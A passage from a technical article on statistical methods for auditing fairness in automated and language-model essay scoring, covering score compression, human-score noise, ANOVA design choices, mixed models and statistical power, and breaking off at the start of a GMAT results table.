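The slope *b* would be 1 for a perfect scorer and is 0 for the random one. Now take a group whose human scores average μ_g. Its machine scores average μ + *b*(μ_g − μ), and subtracting μ_g gives:

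mean error of the group = −(1 − *b*)(μ_g − μ)

This formula has no term for how the machine treats the group. The mean error is negative for groups above the overall average and positive for groups below it, and its size grows as the machine gets less accurate.

The formula reproduces the simulation well. The variance was about 0.57 for the human scores and 0.25 for the added noise, which gives *b* = 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.25) = 0.69. The overall average was about 2.76, so the German speakers' average should drop from 3.35 to 2.76 + 0.69 × 0.59 = 3.17. Loukina and colleagues report 3.16.

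The same thing is easier to see in an invented example, where a machine with *b* = 0.8 scores essays by two groups of 100 writers on a six-point scale.

| Human score | Average machine score | Error | Writers in group A | Writers in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | −0.3 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.1 | +0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.3 | +0.3 | 10 | 25 |
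| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 15 |

The machine scores essays with the same human score in the same way, whoever wrote them, so CSD is 0. But the human scores average 4.15 in group A and 2.85 in group B, while the machine scores average 4.02 and 2.98, so group A loses 0.13 points on average and group B gains 0.13. The human scores in each group have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which makes the SMDs −0.11 and +0.11. An auditor using the 0.10 threshold would flag both groups.

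Many developers stretch the machine's scores until their mean and spread match those of the human scores. Casabianca and colleagues point out that this gives the highest possible QWK, though not the smallest squared error. Stretching reduces compression but doesn't always eliminate it. In the simulation, it would have cut the German speakers' loss from 0.19 points to about 0.10. Johnson and McCaffrey show algebraically that the loss disappears only if the machine's scores agree with a human reader's as closely as two readers' scores agree with each other.

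Writers lose marks even though the machine isn't reacting to their group. Suppose a course admits everyone with a 5 or above, and the machine gives every essay exactly the average in the table. Human readers would admit 40 writers from group A and 10 from group B. The machine would admit 15 from group A and none from group B, even though group B's average score is higher with machine scoring.

Score compression does harm when there is a fixed pass mark or when someone compares machine scores with older human scores. If a university only ranks candidates marked by the same machine, compression alone does no harm because it doesn't change their order. General language models, including GPT-4o, can also compress scores.

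The remedy depends on the cause. Loukina and colleagues argue that for a scorer like the high-noise one, looking for quirks in how the engine handles German speakers would be counterproductive. Developers would do better to improve the engine's accuracy overall, especially at the ends of the scale.

### Noise in the human scores

CSD appears to be the best of the measures in the simulation, but the simulation's design favored it. Loukina and colleagues treated the human score as exact and built their simulated scorers from it. Human readers disagree, though, and in their data the scores two readers gave the same answers correlated at only 0.66.

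A single human score *H* is the essay's true score *T* plus noise, where *T* is the average mark the essay would get if every possible reader marked it. The noise averages out over many essays, so it doesn't distort a group's mean signed error, but it does distort comparisons between groups at equal human score.

Suppose the true scores average 4 in group A and 3 in group B. Within each group, the human scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.3 is noise and 0.7 reflects real differences between essays. Group A essays with a human score of 4 have true scores that average 4, because 4 is the group's average. In group B, a 4 is well above average, and some essays received it because the reader was generous. The true scores of all group B essays with a human score of 4 therefore average only 3 + 0.7 × (4 − 3) = 3.7.

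A perfect machine, one that always gives the true score, would therefore give 4.0 to the group A essays and 3.7 to the group B essays. An auditor comparing writers at equal human scores would conclude that it takes 0.3 points from group B. In general:

false gap at equal human score = (1 − reliability) × (difference in group averages)

Reliability here is the share of variation in human scores that isn't noise, which is 0.7 in the example. The correlation between two readers' scores estimates it.

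Noise in the readers' scores makes the lower-scoring group look undermarked on CSD. Compression has the opposite effect on OSD and the SMD, where it makes the higher-scoring group look undermarked.

Loukina and colleagues also tested a real speech-scoring engine on the same answers. Compared with Spanish speakers who had the same human score, it marked German speakers 0.16 points higher and Japanese speakers 0.33 points lower, a gap of 0.49. The two groups' average human scores were 1.06 points apart, so with a human-score reliability of 0.66, even a perfect scorer would show a gap of about 0.34 × 1.06 = 0.36. This calculation is rough because it applies one reliability to every group and leaves out the engine's own compression of scores. Still, much of the apparent bias towards German speakers and against Japanese speakers could come from noise in the human scores.

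Johnson and McCaffrey raise this objection to CSD-style regressions in general and offer two ways to compare writers with equal true scores instead. Both methods require some essays that two people have scored independently.

One method is errors-in-variables regression. The auditor estimates the noise variance of the human scores as half the average squared difference between the two marks on double-marked essays, then regresses the machine score on the human score and group. An ordinary regression finds the slope by dividing the covariance of machine and human scores by the variance of the human scores. The corrected regression subtracts the noise variance from the divisor first. In the example, the ordinary slope is 0.7 / 1 = 0.7. The groups are 1 point apart on both scores, so 1 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 points of the machine-score gap appear as a group effect. The corrected slope is 0.7 / (1 −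 0.3) = 1, so the group effect is zero.

The other method is a structural equation model, which treats the true score as a hidden variable that the human marks and the machine score both reflect. It tests whether the line relating machine score to true score has the same slope and intercept in every group, and whether machine scores scatter equally around it. Comparing the scatter can also reveal whether a machine marks one group more erratically. The model assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, and Johnson and McCaffrey say its performance when that assumption fails needs more study.

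They tried both methods, a structural equation model and a regression, on US middle-school students' written answers to three reading questions. Each question had 16,000 to 18,500 answers, about 5% of which had a second human score. Their automated scorer was deliberately crude and looked only at which two-letter sequences an answer contained. The structural equation model found statistically significant unfairness on all three questions, and the regression found it on two. The effects were tiny on the first two questions. On the third, which asked students to argue which of two positions was more persuasive, Asian students gained an average of 0.11 points on a four-point scale, and American Indian and Alaska Native students lost an average of 0.12.

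The scorer gave higher scores for letter pairs such as "tw" and "mo", which occur in the question's wording ("two", "more"). Asian students repeated that wording more often. Compression can't explain this effect, and an auditor would want to find causes like it.

Another method, proposed by Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, combines the human and machine scores into one estimate of the true score and compares groups at equal values of that estimate. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) presents a test meant to work better in small samples.

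Measures of accuracy need a correction too, because noisy readers add to every squared error. If readers are less consistent on one group's essays, OSA will rise even for a perfect machine. Casabianca and colleagues subtract the noise variance from the average squared error to get the error against the true score, and then compute the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error against *T*) / (variance of *T*)

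A PRMSE of 1 means the machine predicts the true score perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average. Other ETS researchers had already proposed PRMSE to judge accuracy. An auditor could compute it for each group, although it isn't a fairness measure. PRMSE can be poor even when the usual figures look good. Casabianca and colleagues mention one question with a PRMSE of only 0.25, but a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01.

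The available data usually limit the use of these corrections. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) notes that PRMSE requires more than one human score. In FCE, only 97 scripts have several marks, so an auditor could estimate the noise only roughly. All these corrections also assume that the readers' errors are random. If the readers are biased against a group, the true score includes that bias.

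### Why the measures conflict

The measures define fairness differently, so better data would not make them agree. In the earlier six-point example, a machine that ignored group scored group A 0.13 points too low on average and group B 0.13 points too high. A developer could correct the averages by adding 0.13 to every group A score and subtracting 0.13 from every group B score, which would bring OSD to 0. But of two writers with a human score of 4, the one in group A would then get 4.03 and the one in group B 3.77, purely because of their group, and CSD would no longer be 0.

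As long as the machine is imperfect and the groups have different human averages, one of the two has to give. Loukina and colleagues ran into this with three versions of their real engine:

| Version | Correlation with human scores | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 speech features | 0.71 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| A separate model for each first language | 0.72 | n.s. | 0.135 |
| Only the 34 features least related to first language | 0.67 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

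Training a separate model for each language removed the overall score difference (OSD) but more than doubled the conditional score difference (CSD). Dropping the features most related to first language halved CSD but raised OSD. The two measures can also point in opposite directions. When the model used all 77 features, German speakers lost 0.11 points relative to Spanish speakers overall, but gained 0.16 points relative to Spanish speakers with the same human score.

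The choice of measure should depend on how the marks are used. If a testing programme replaces its readers with a machine and then compares a group's average with last year's, the mean signed error, SMD and OSD are relevant because they show whether the machine has shifted that average. If people from different groups compete for the same places, equally good work should get equal marks. CSD tests for this, preferably with a correction for noise, and Loukina and colleagues think an engine that fails it would be unacceptable in a high-stakes international exam. OSA and the MAE difference show whether the marks are equally accurate for all groups, which may be enough if several countries use the same engine and never compare scores with one another.

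None of these measures requires groups to get the same average mark. Johnson and McCaffrey consider that requirement too strict for a test, since it would penalise a group that really does write better.

A university that sees only the machine's score also needs to know whether a 3 means the same thing regardless of who got it. For the high-noise scorer in the simulation, it doesn't. Going by the published mix of marks, answers that it scored 3.0 would have had human scores averaging about 3.1 for German speakers and 2.9 for Japanese speakers.

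## Multi-way analysis of variance applied to scoring error

The SMD, OSD and CSD each describe one scorer and one way of grouping the writers. Oketch and colleagues compared eight language models on five types of writing prompt, once by age and once by race, which makes 80 gaps. They tested these together with ANOVA, which can reveal biases that an overall average hides. ANOVA compares the differences between groups with a measure of chance variation, and it's easy to choose the wrong measure when each essay has eight scores.

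### Variation between and within groups

Ronald Fisher developed analysis of variance (ANOVA) in the 1920s for crop trials. It splits the variation in an outcome into a part between groups and a part within them. The part between groups is the variation that would remain if every essay had its group's average error. For the six invented essays, the part between groups is 2.67 out of a total of 4, as in the OSD calculation, and the part within groups is 1.33.

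To compare the two sums, we divide each by its degrees of freedom, the number of values in it that can vary freely. Two group averages around one overall average leave 1 degree of freedom, and six essays around two group averages leave 4. The F ratio divides one result by the other:

F = (2.67 / 1) / (1.33 / 4) = 8.0

If the machine treated both groups alike, their average errors would still differ a little by chance. The top and bottom of the ratio would then both estimate the same chance variation, and F would average about 1 in a reasonably large sample. With six essays, chance alone produces an F of 8 or more slightly less than 5% of the time, so the result just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. That figure depends on the errors being independent, roughly bell-shaped in distribution and equally spread in both groups.

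F depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. If the same pattern of errors occurred in 600 essays, F would be 1,196. An effect size measures only the size of the difference. The most common one, eta squared, is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. For signed errors it equals OSD, which is 0.67 here. Eta squared tends to be too high in very small samples. With six essays in two equal groups, chance alone would produce an average eta squared of 0.2.

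When an analysis has several factors, researchers often report partial eta squared, which divides the variation a factor explains by the sum of that variation and the leftover error. The denominator leaves out variation explained by the other factors, so partial eta squared can be much larger than ordinary eta squared. Comparing two audits therefore requires knowing which measure each one used.

Single-factor ANOVA is enough if an audit has one scorer and one grouping. The Learning Agency tested ChatGPT's scores for bias using Welch's t-test to compare two groups and ANOVA to compare more than two. Welch's t-test does not assume that the two groups' scores are equally spread out.

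### Two factors and their interaction

Adding a second factor to the analysis can remove a misleading difference between groups. Suppose a machine marks essays that make suggestions 0.05 too low on a 0–1 scale, whoever writes them, and marks letters correctly. If suggestions make up 40% of older writers' essays and 10% of younger writers' essays, the average error is −0.02 for the older group and −0.005 for the younger one. A one-factor ANOVA would show this gap as an effect of age, but the age gap disappears once prompt type is included.

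Adding a factor can also reveal a bias. In this invented audit, two models score equal numbers of essays by younger and older writers, again on a 0–1 scale:

| Average error | Younger writers | Older writers | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Model B | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Both models | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0 |

A factor's main effect is the difference it makes, averaged over all the other factors. The main effect of age is zero here, because both age groups have an average error of +0.02. The main effect of the scoring model is 0.02, because model A's errors average +0.03 and model B's average +0.01. Neither figure reveals that model A favours older writers and model B favours younger ones.

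The interaction between age and model does show it. ANOVA builds each cell of the table from an overall average of 0.02, plus or minus 0.01 for the model, nothing for age, and plus or minus 0.01 for the combination of the two. For older writers scored by model A:

0.02 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.04

On an exam marked out of 40, a gap of 0.02 is 0.8 of a mark. That's small, but a school will normally use one model, not the average of two, so older writers at a school that uses model B are at a disadvantage even though the main effect is zero. If both models had favoured older writers, one by 0.02 and the other by 0.06, the main effect of 0.04 would have had the right direction for both models, though not the right size. An auditor should therefore look at the interactions before drawing any conclusion from a main effect.

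### The model in the 2025 audit

The analysis by Oketch and colleagues has three factors: prompt type (*p*), age (*a*) and scoring model (*s*). It also controls for the specific prompt (*d*), since two prompts of the same type can differ in difficulty. The equation for age is:

Δᵢⱼₖ = pᵢ/d + pᵢ + aⱼ + sₖ + (pa)ᵢⱼ + (ps)ᵢₖ + (as)ⱼₖ + (pas)ᵢⱼₖ + εᵢⱼₖ

The subscripts *i*, *j* and *k* index prompt type, age group and scoring model. A separate equation for race is identical except that *r* replaces *a*. Δ is scoring error with the sign reversed, which reverses the direction of each effect but does not change the F ratios.

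| Term | What a large effect would mean |
|---|---|
| pᵢ | The models overmark some types of prompt relative to others |
| aⱼ | Errors differ between younger and older writers, averaged over prompt types and models |
| sₖ | Some models are harsher than others |
| (pa)ᵢⱼ | The age gap depends on the type of prompt |
| (ps)ᵢₖ | Some models are unusually harsh or lenient on certain types of prompt |
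| (as)ⱼₖ | The age gap depends on the model, as with models A and B |
| (pas)ᵢⱼₖ | The age gap depends on the combination, for example if one model undermarks older writers, but only on commentaries |
| pᵢ/d | Specific prompts of the same type differ from one another |
| εᵢⱼₖ | Random error: everything the other terms leave unexplained |

Although pᵢ/d looks like a division, it almost certainly means that each specific prompt belongs to one prompt type.

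Only the four terms containing *a* concern fairness between age groups. If every model overmarks letters, that may be a problem for the exam, but it doesn't favour one age group over the other on the same task.

*When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023), by Marialena Bevilacqua, Kezia Oketch and others, used a similar design to compare machine scores for essays written by people and by ChatGPT. It also had three factors (the type of prompt, the scoring model and whether a person wrote the text), and it used a three-way ANOVA because simpler comparisons are poorly suited to so many possible interactions. The 2025 audit applies the same approach to fairness, replacing the human-or-ChatGPT factor with the writer's age or race.

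Both studies describe their analysis as a split-plot design, a term from farming trials. A farmer can easily put different fertilisers on neighbouring strips of one field, but may have to irrigate the whole field or none of it. Ten fields with eight strips each give 80 harvests, but a test of irrigation still has only ten fields to compare. In the audit, the writer's age is like irrigation because it is the same for every score of an essay. The scoring model is like fertiliser because all the models can score the same essay.

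### Eight scores of one essay

If a human reader scores an essay 0.1 too low, all eight models' scoring errors for that essay will be 0.1 too high, because each error is the model's score minus the same human score. The models may also share tendencies, such as giving longer essays higher scores, that push their errors on an essay in the same direction. So eight scores of one essay provide much less information about age bias than single scores of eight different essays.

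The design effect measures how much less. If *m* is the number of scores per essay and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models on the same essay, then:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With eight models and a correlation of 0.6, which is an assumed figure, this comes to 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2.

To see where the formula comes from, give each error a variance of 1. With a correlation of 0.6, all eight errors share 0.6 of that variance, and 0.4 is specific to each model. Averaging over the eight models shrinks only the specific part:

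variance of an essay's average error = 0.6 + 0.4 / 8 = 0.65

If the eight errors were independent, the variance of their average would be 1 / 8 = 0.125. The true variance is 0.65, which is 5.2 times as large. Because a standard error is the square root of a variance, an auditor who treats all the scores as independent gets a standard error for the age gap that is too small by a factor of about 2.3. If there were no age bias, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one about 39% of the time.

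The FCE corpus has 2,466 essays, so eight models produce 19,728 scores. If the models' errors on the same essay have a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 5.2, and the scores estimate an age gap averaged over the models about as precisely as 3,800 independent scores would. The design effect would be 2.4 at a correlation of 0.2 and 7.3 at a correlation of 0.9.

One simple solution is to average the eight errors for each essay and compare age groups on those averages. If no scores are missing, a split-plot ANOVA gives exactly the same test of age. It divides the age effect by the variation between essays in the same age group, and divides any effect involving the scoring model by the leftover variation within essays. A pooled error term mixes these two kinds of variation. The table shows what happens to each test when there is no real effect and the correlation is 0.6.

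| Effect tested | Mean square from chance alone | Correct denominator | Typical F, correct denominator | Typical F, pooled error of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 5.2 | Between essays in the same age group: 5.2 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Age × scoring model | 0.4 | Left over within essays: 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Pooling makes it too easy to find an age bias that all the models share and too hard to find one that differs between models. The age-by-model interaction compares models on the same essays and human scores, so most of the shared error cancels out. Because a pooled analysis doesn't account for this, its standard error for the interaction is about 1.6 times too large, and it could easily miss the opposite biases of models A and B.

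### Which error term the audit used

The printed equation has a single error term, ε, and no term for the essay or the writer. A split-plot analysis needs at least two sources of random error, so either the equation is shorthand or the analysis wasn't split-plot in the usual sense. An ANOVA table would have shown which, but Oketch and colleagues don't print one for their fairness tests.

They do print one for a second analysis with the same design, in which language models scored essays by people and by other language models. F is a mean square divided by an error term, so dividing each mean square by its F recovers the error term:

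| Effect | Mean square | F | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt type | 916,900 | 62,074.90 | 14.77 |
| Who wrote the text | 288,144 | 19,507.59 | 14.77 |
| Scoring model | 21,674 | 1,467.32 | 14.77 |
| Writer × scoring model | 31.26 | 2.12 | 14.75 |

The remaining interactions also give about 14.7 or 14.8, and rounding explains the small differences. That analysis evidently tested every effect against one pooled error, even though several models had scored each text. The fairness analysis has the same structure and equation, so it probably did too, but this is an inference from a different table. The team's public code should show which error term the fairness tests used.

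If the team did pool the error, how much that matters depends on the claim being tested. Pooling makes the test for an age bias common to all the models too likely to find one, so the fact that it found none is fairly reassuring. But the abstract's fairness claim is that open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 show no significant difference from GPT-4. This concerns the interaction between group and scoring model, and pooling makes the test of that interaction too weak.

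The paper says the team converted the language models' scores to a 0–1 range, but the table gives a variance of 14.77, and scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The scores in this table must be on some other scale, most likely the original ones, with top marks from 3 to 60. In that case, much of the very large F for prompt type reflects the number of marks available. The fairness results seem to be on the 0–1 scale, since the paper describes gaps in percentages. Anyone copying the design should still check the scale first, because on the original FCE scales the questions marked out of 40 would far outweigh those marked out of 5.

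### Two essays per writer, and mixed models

Averaging over the eight models doesn't make all the essays independent, because about 1,240 people wrote the 2,466 essays. If a model penalizes how someone uses English articles, it will probably undermark both of that person's essays. If the average errors on a writer's two essays have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect rises from 5.2 to 5.2 × 1.3 = 6.8, and the naive standard error is 2.6 times too small.

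Cambridge's marking of the exam could further complicate the comparison. Oketch and colleagues mention that each candidate received a composite score across the two tasks. If an auditor used that composite as the human score for each essay, even a perfect machine would appear to make mistakes. If a candidate's letter deserves 0.8 and the story 0.6, for example, the composite is 0.7, and a machine that scored both correctly would appear to have an error of +0.1 on the letter and −0.1 on the story. These errors cancel for each writer, but they would distort comparisons between prompt types, and between age groups within a prompt type if one group tends to be better at letters.

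Mixed models handle repeated measurements more flexibly than the classical split-plot ANOVA. They combine fixed effects, the specific differences an auditor wants to estimate, with random effects for things like writers, which the auditor treats as a sample from a larger population. A suitable model for FCE would be:

scoring error = age, prompt type, scoring model and their interactions + writer + essay + specific prompt + leftover error

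With terms for writer and essay, the statistical model estimates from the data how strongly repeated scores resemble each other. It then tests the age gap mainly against the variation between writers, and the age-by-model interaction against the variation within essays, so the auditor doesn't have to choose the denominator for each test by hand.

Mixed models also handle missing scores better. Language models sometimes refuse a task, return something other than a number or can't fit the text within their input limit. The few-shot tests excluded OLMo 2 because the added example essays would often have exceeded its limit. A classical repeated-measures analysis often drops an essay if one of its eight scores is missing, while a mixed model uses the other seven. The mixed model still assumes that whether a score is missing is unrelated to what its error would have been, which may not hold if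 a language model refuses mostly very weak essays.

Treating prompts as a random effect lets an auditor draw conclusions about prompts outside the sample. Ideally, the model also lets the age gap vary by prompt. Otherwise, a large gap on one popular prompt can look like a general bias, with a misleadingly small standard error.

A basic mixed model, like the design-effect formula, assumes that errors are equally correlated between every pair of scoring models, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably make more similar mistakes than GPT-4 and Llama 2 do. The auditor can estimate separate correlations or apply the standard Greenhouse–Geisser correction to the ANOVA.

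### Unequal cells

ANOVA is simplest when every combination of factors has the same number of essays, but the FCE data are far from balanced. The audit lists 1,237 answers to question 1, which is always a letter, and 1,229 answers to all other questions combined. This fits the exam's format at the time, in which everyone answered question 1 and then chose a second task. Letters therefore make up at least half the data, and the answers to other prompt types come from writers who chose them.

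Two versions of question 5, about set books, have only 15 and 14 answers. If a fifth of the writers were 26 or older, the version with 14 answers would have about 3 from that group. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in scoring errors, the age gap on that version would have a standard error of about 0.13. A real gap of 0.05 would be too small to detect, and an observed gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

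The agreement figures show how unstable results from such small samples are. On one FCE prompt, GPT-4's QWK is 0.729 without example essays and −0.812 with three of them. On another, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and several other models all have a QWK of exactly −0.111, which would be very unlikely in a large sample. Grouping prompts into five types helps, but the analysis still divides the smallest types by age or race.

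Unequal numbers also make the factors overlap. If older writers choose more suggestion tasks, some of the variation in error could be attributed to either age or prompt type, and ANOVA needs a rule for dividing it. With sequential (Type I) sums of squares, whichever factor the analyst enters first is credited with the shared variation. Type III sums of squares adjust each factor for all the others. Statistical packages have different defaults, so two people can get different F ratios from the same data and equation. Oketch and colleagues don't state which rule they used.

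### What an average error leaves out

The audit analyzes signed errors, which can cancel out, so a machine could score older writers far more erratically than younger ones without producing any age effect. The extra scatter would go into the error term and make every other difference harder to detect. Running the same analysis on absolute or squared errors would reveal the problem and require no new scores.

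The audit's term for its differences in scoring error, "disparate impact", can also mislead, because it usually refers to decisions. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi, 2025) defines disparate impact as the rate at which a protected group gets a positive prediction, divided by the rate for the privileged group. An average scoring error can't be converted into that ratio, because the ratio depends on how many essays are near the pass mark. A gap of 0.02 in scoring error might change few results or many.

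Scores are also bounded, so on a 0–1 scale a machine can add at most 0.05 to an essay that human readers gave 0.95, but can take off up to 0.95. Errors for a group of excellent writers will therefore tend to be negative and lopsided, which violates ANOVA's assumption that errors have a similar shape and equal spread across groups. Averages are fairly robust to this with hundreds of essays, but not with a handful. Short scales add to the problem because on a question marked from 0 to 5 in whole marks, the smallest possible disagreement is 0.2 on the 0–1 scale.

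The equation also leaves out writing quality, as measured by the human score, so score compression can show up as a group effect. Suppose older writers' human scores average 0.1 higher, and each extra point in the human score raises the machine score by only half a point. Older writers will then appear undermarked by 0.05 relative to younger ones, which is as large as the biggest gaps the audit reports for any prompt type.

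An auditor can add the human score to the model, which turns the analysis into an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). This measures much the same thing as CSD and has the same weakness when the human scores are noisy. It is sensible to report results both with and without the human score. If the age gap disappears when the human score is added, compression is a likely explanation. A gap that remains deserves a closer look.

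### Many tests from one analysis

Each of the two equations yields seven F tests for its main factors and interactions, four of which involve the writer's group. That makes eight chances to find a bias by age or race. If the machine were perfectly fair, each test had a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

Looking at charts after the analysis adds more comparisons. Eight models, five prompt types and two ways of grouping the writers give 80 gaps. If there were no real differences, about four of these would still look significant by chance at the 5% level, so any single model and prompt type that stands out calls for caution.

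The usual remedy is to choose the main tests in advance and apply a stricter threshold to them. Dividing 5% by eight, for instance, gives a threshold of about 0.6% per test. The stricter threshold makes real biases harder to detect, and even without it, a non-significant F does not prove fairness. ANOVA does, however, test an interaction once, as a whole, before anyone compares individual cells.

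### Age and race in separate models

Because the audit analyses age and race separately, it can't detect a bias that depends on both. In this invented example the four groups are the same size:

| Average error | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Non-Asian | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relative to the human readers, the machine scores younger Asian writers 0.06 lower than younger non-Asian writers. A model that includes age, race and their interaction would detect this difference. The age-only model shows no difference between younger and older writers, and the race-only model shows none between Asian and non-Asian writers.

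Bias against people with particular combinations of attributes is a known problem in language technology. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, argue that a fair model has to work for combinations of attributes as well as for each attribute alone. Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, found that bias often grows when attributes combine. The audit's team tested combinations such as older women and lower-income women in its Swahili study, so lack of interest doesn't explain why this audit omitted combinations.

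Separate analyses of race and age can also confound their effects. If the Asian writers in the sample are younger on average, a scoring model that undermarks young people will appear to undermark Asian people in an analysis that leaves out age. Including both attributes in one analysis avoids this, provided there are enough writers in each of the four groups. Splitting those groups by five prompt types would leave very few writers in some cells, so it would make sense to start with age, race, the scoring model and their interactions, and treat the prompt as a random effect.

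### A metric or a model

*Should Fairness Be a Metric or a Model?* (2024), by Lalor, Abbasi, Oketch, Yang and Nicole Forsgren, makes the case for this approach. Oketch and colleagues cite it for their definition of bias. It argues that most fairness work relies on single metrics, each measuring one disparity for one protected group. Real systems make mistakes on people who belong to several groups at once, and their output then feeds into further decisions. A metric taken at the start of that process may reveal little about who is disadvantaged at the end.

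The 2024 paper distinguishes between representational harm, which it measures through a model's errors on different groups, and allocational harm, which arises when people use the model's output to distribute something of value. Its framework, FAIR-Frame, models several protected attributes together for both kinds of harm. The paper tests the framework on text classification with more than 50,000 documents, 28,000 users and seven protected attributes, and then on three policy outcomes with 5.41 million observations. FAIR-Frame's estimates of representational harm matched the later allocational harm more closely than existing metrics did.

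Researchers outside that group have similar concerns about metrics. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes how, in practice, developers often try to reduce bias by making a system satisfy one arbitrarily chosen metric, without looking for the cause of the bias. For example, a developer might force an essay scorer's OSD to zero even if that made its CSD worse.

The argument for modelling is strongest when factors interact or overlap. No single average would have revealed the opposite biases of models A and B, or shown that an apparent age gap came from the choice of tasks. But metrics and models differ less than the title suggests. OSD and CSD come from regressions, and anyone deciding whether to use the scorer still has to reduce a fitted ANOVA to a few numbers.

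Modelling also makes some of the arbitrary choices less visible. The analyst must choose the factors, error terms, sums of squares and cut-offs for age, and any of these can change the result. A testing programme can publish an SMD with a fixed limit of 0.10, and outsiders can recalculate it from a table of averages, but they need the full equation and preferably the code to check an ANOVA.

The 2025 audit also uses only part of what the 2024 paper recommends. It puts age and race into separate models, although the ability to analyse several attributes together was one of the 2024 paper's main reasons for preferring a model. It also measures scoring errors but not later outcomes, such as who passes, so FAIR-Frame's success at predicting allocational harm may not carry over to essay scoring. Testing whether it does would require real pass marks or admissions decisions, along with the scores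 behind them.

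## Matching, statistical power and tests for a negligible gap

An ANOVA may find no significant difference in scoring error between two groups even when the machine treats them differently. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can occur either because any difference is too small to matter or because the study had too few people, or too much noise, to detect a difference that does matter.

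Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding, drawn from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% mention that an effect might exist but have gone undetected.

If a fairness audit treats a non-significant difference as evidence of no bias, a small sample makes the scoring system more likely to pass. A testing company that compares ten essays from each group will almost always find no significant difference unless the bias is very large.

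### Power and sample size

Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result if a real gap of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace that figure to a judgment that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a miss. That weighting may not suit a fairness audit, where a false alarm leads to an investigation and a miss leaves writers with the wrong marks, so 90% seems a better target.

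To compare the mean errors of two equal groups, an auditor needs roughly this many writers in each:

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of scoring errors within a group and δ is the gap to detect. For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

Suppose errors on a 1–6 scale have a standard deviation of 0.7. Detecting a gap of 0.2 points with 80% power requires 2 × 0.49 × 2.8² / 0.04 = 192 writers per group. Detecting a gap of 0.1 requires 768 per group, because halving the gap quadruples the sample, or about 1,030 at 90% power. Having eight models score each essay doesn't multiply the sample size by eight, because these figures count writers.

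When one group is small, its size limits how small a gap an audit can reliably detect, however large the other group is. If an audit compared 60 writers of two or more races, about as many as ELLIPSE has, with thousands of other writers whose errors had the same spread, the gap would have to be about 0.25 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of finding it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the range below such a limit a "no-power zone", where the data can't reveal unfairness even if it exists.

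Naqvi and colleagues recommend doing the power calculation before collecting data and basing it on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value. They also warn that when a small study finds a significant effect, it has probably overestimated the size.

### The GMAT study

The GMAT is an admissions test for business schools. In the 2000s, a human reader and an engine called IntelliMetric each scored most of its essays from 0 to 6. A British test taker wrote in with a concern that the engine might penalise non-American English. *Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT® AWA* (Guo, 2009) investigated that concern and five others, including whether the engine treated Asian, African and Latino Americans differently from white Americans.

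Guo's study is unusual for its time because it planned its sample size for statistical power and named a margin, 0.2 points, as the smallest meaningful difference. It assumed that differences within matched pairs would have a standard deviation of 1.0. The sample-size formula for pairs omits the factor of 2 used for two independent groups, which gives (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.2² = 262. A small correction raised the target for 90% power to 265 pairs, and the study used 300. With 300 pairs, it had only about a 41% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 points.

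The data came from 104,332 people who took the test between March and December 2006. For each comparison, Guo drew 300 people at random from the studied group and found each one a similar partner in the comparison group. The matching used ten variables:

- the human essay score
- the test's verbal and quantitative scores, undergraduate grades and highest level of education
- undergraduate subject, the degree sought and years of work
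- gender and age

Hardly anyone has a partner who matches on all ten variables, so the study used propensity scores. A logistic regression uses the variables to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the studied group, and each member of that group is paired with the person outside it whose probability is closest. Two partners may differ in their grades or careers, but across 300 pairs the differences should roughly cancel out. The main limitation, explained in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, is that this method balances only the characteristics that researchers have measured.

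The matching worked well on the human scores, where the largest remaining gap was 0.09 points. Guo then compared the machine scores alone. The table adds the difference in scoring error, calculated by subtracting the remaining human gap from each machine gap. A positive difference means the machine scoring favoured the studied group.

| Studied group and comparison group | Human score gap | Machine score gap | Difference in scoring error | p-value for machine gap |
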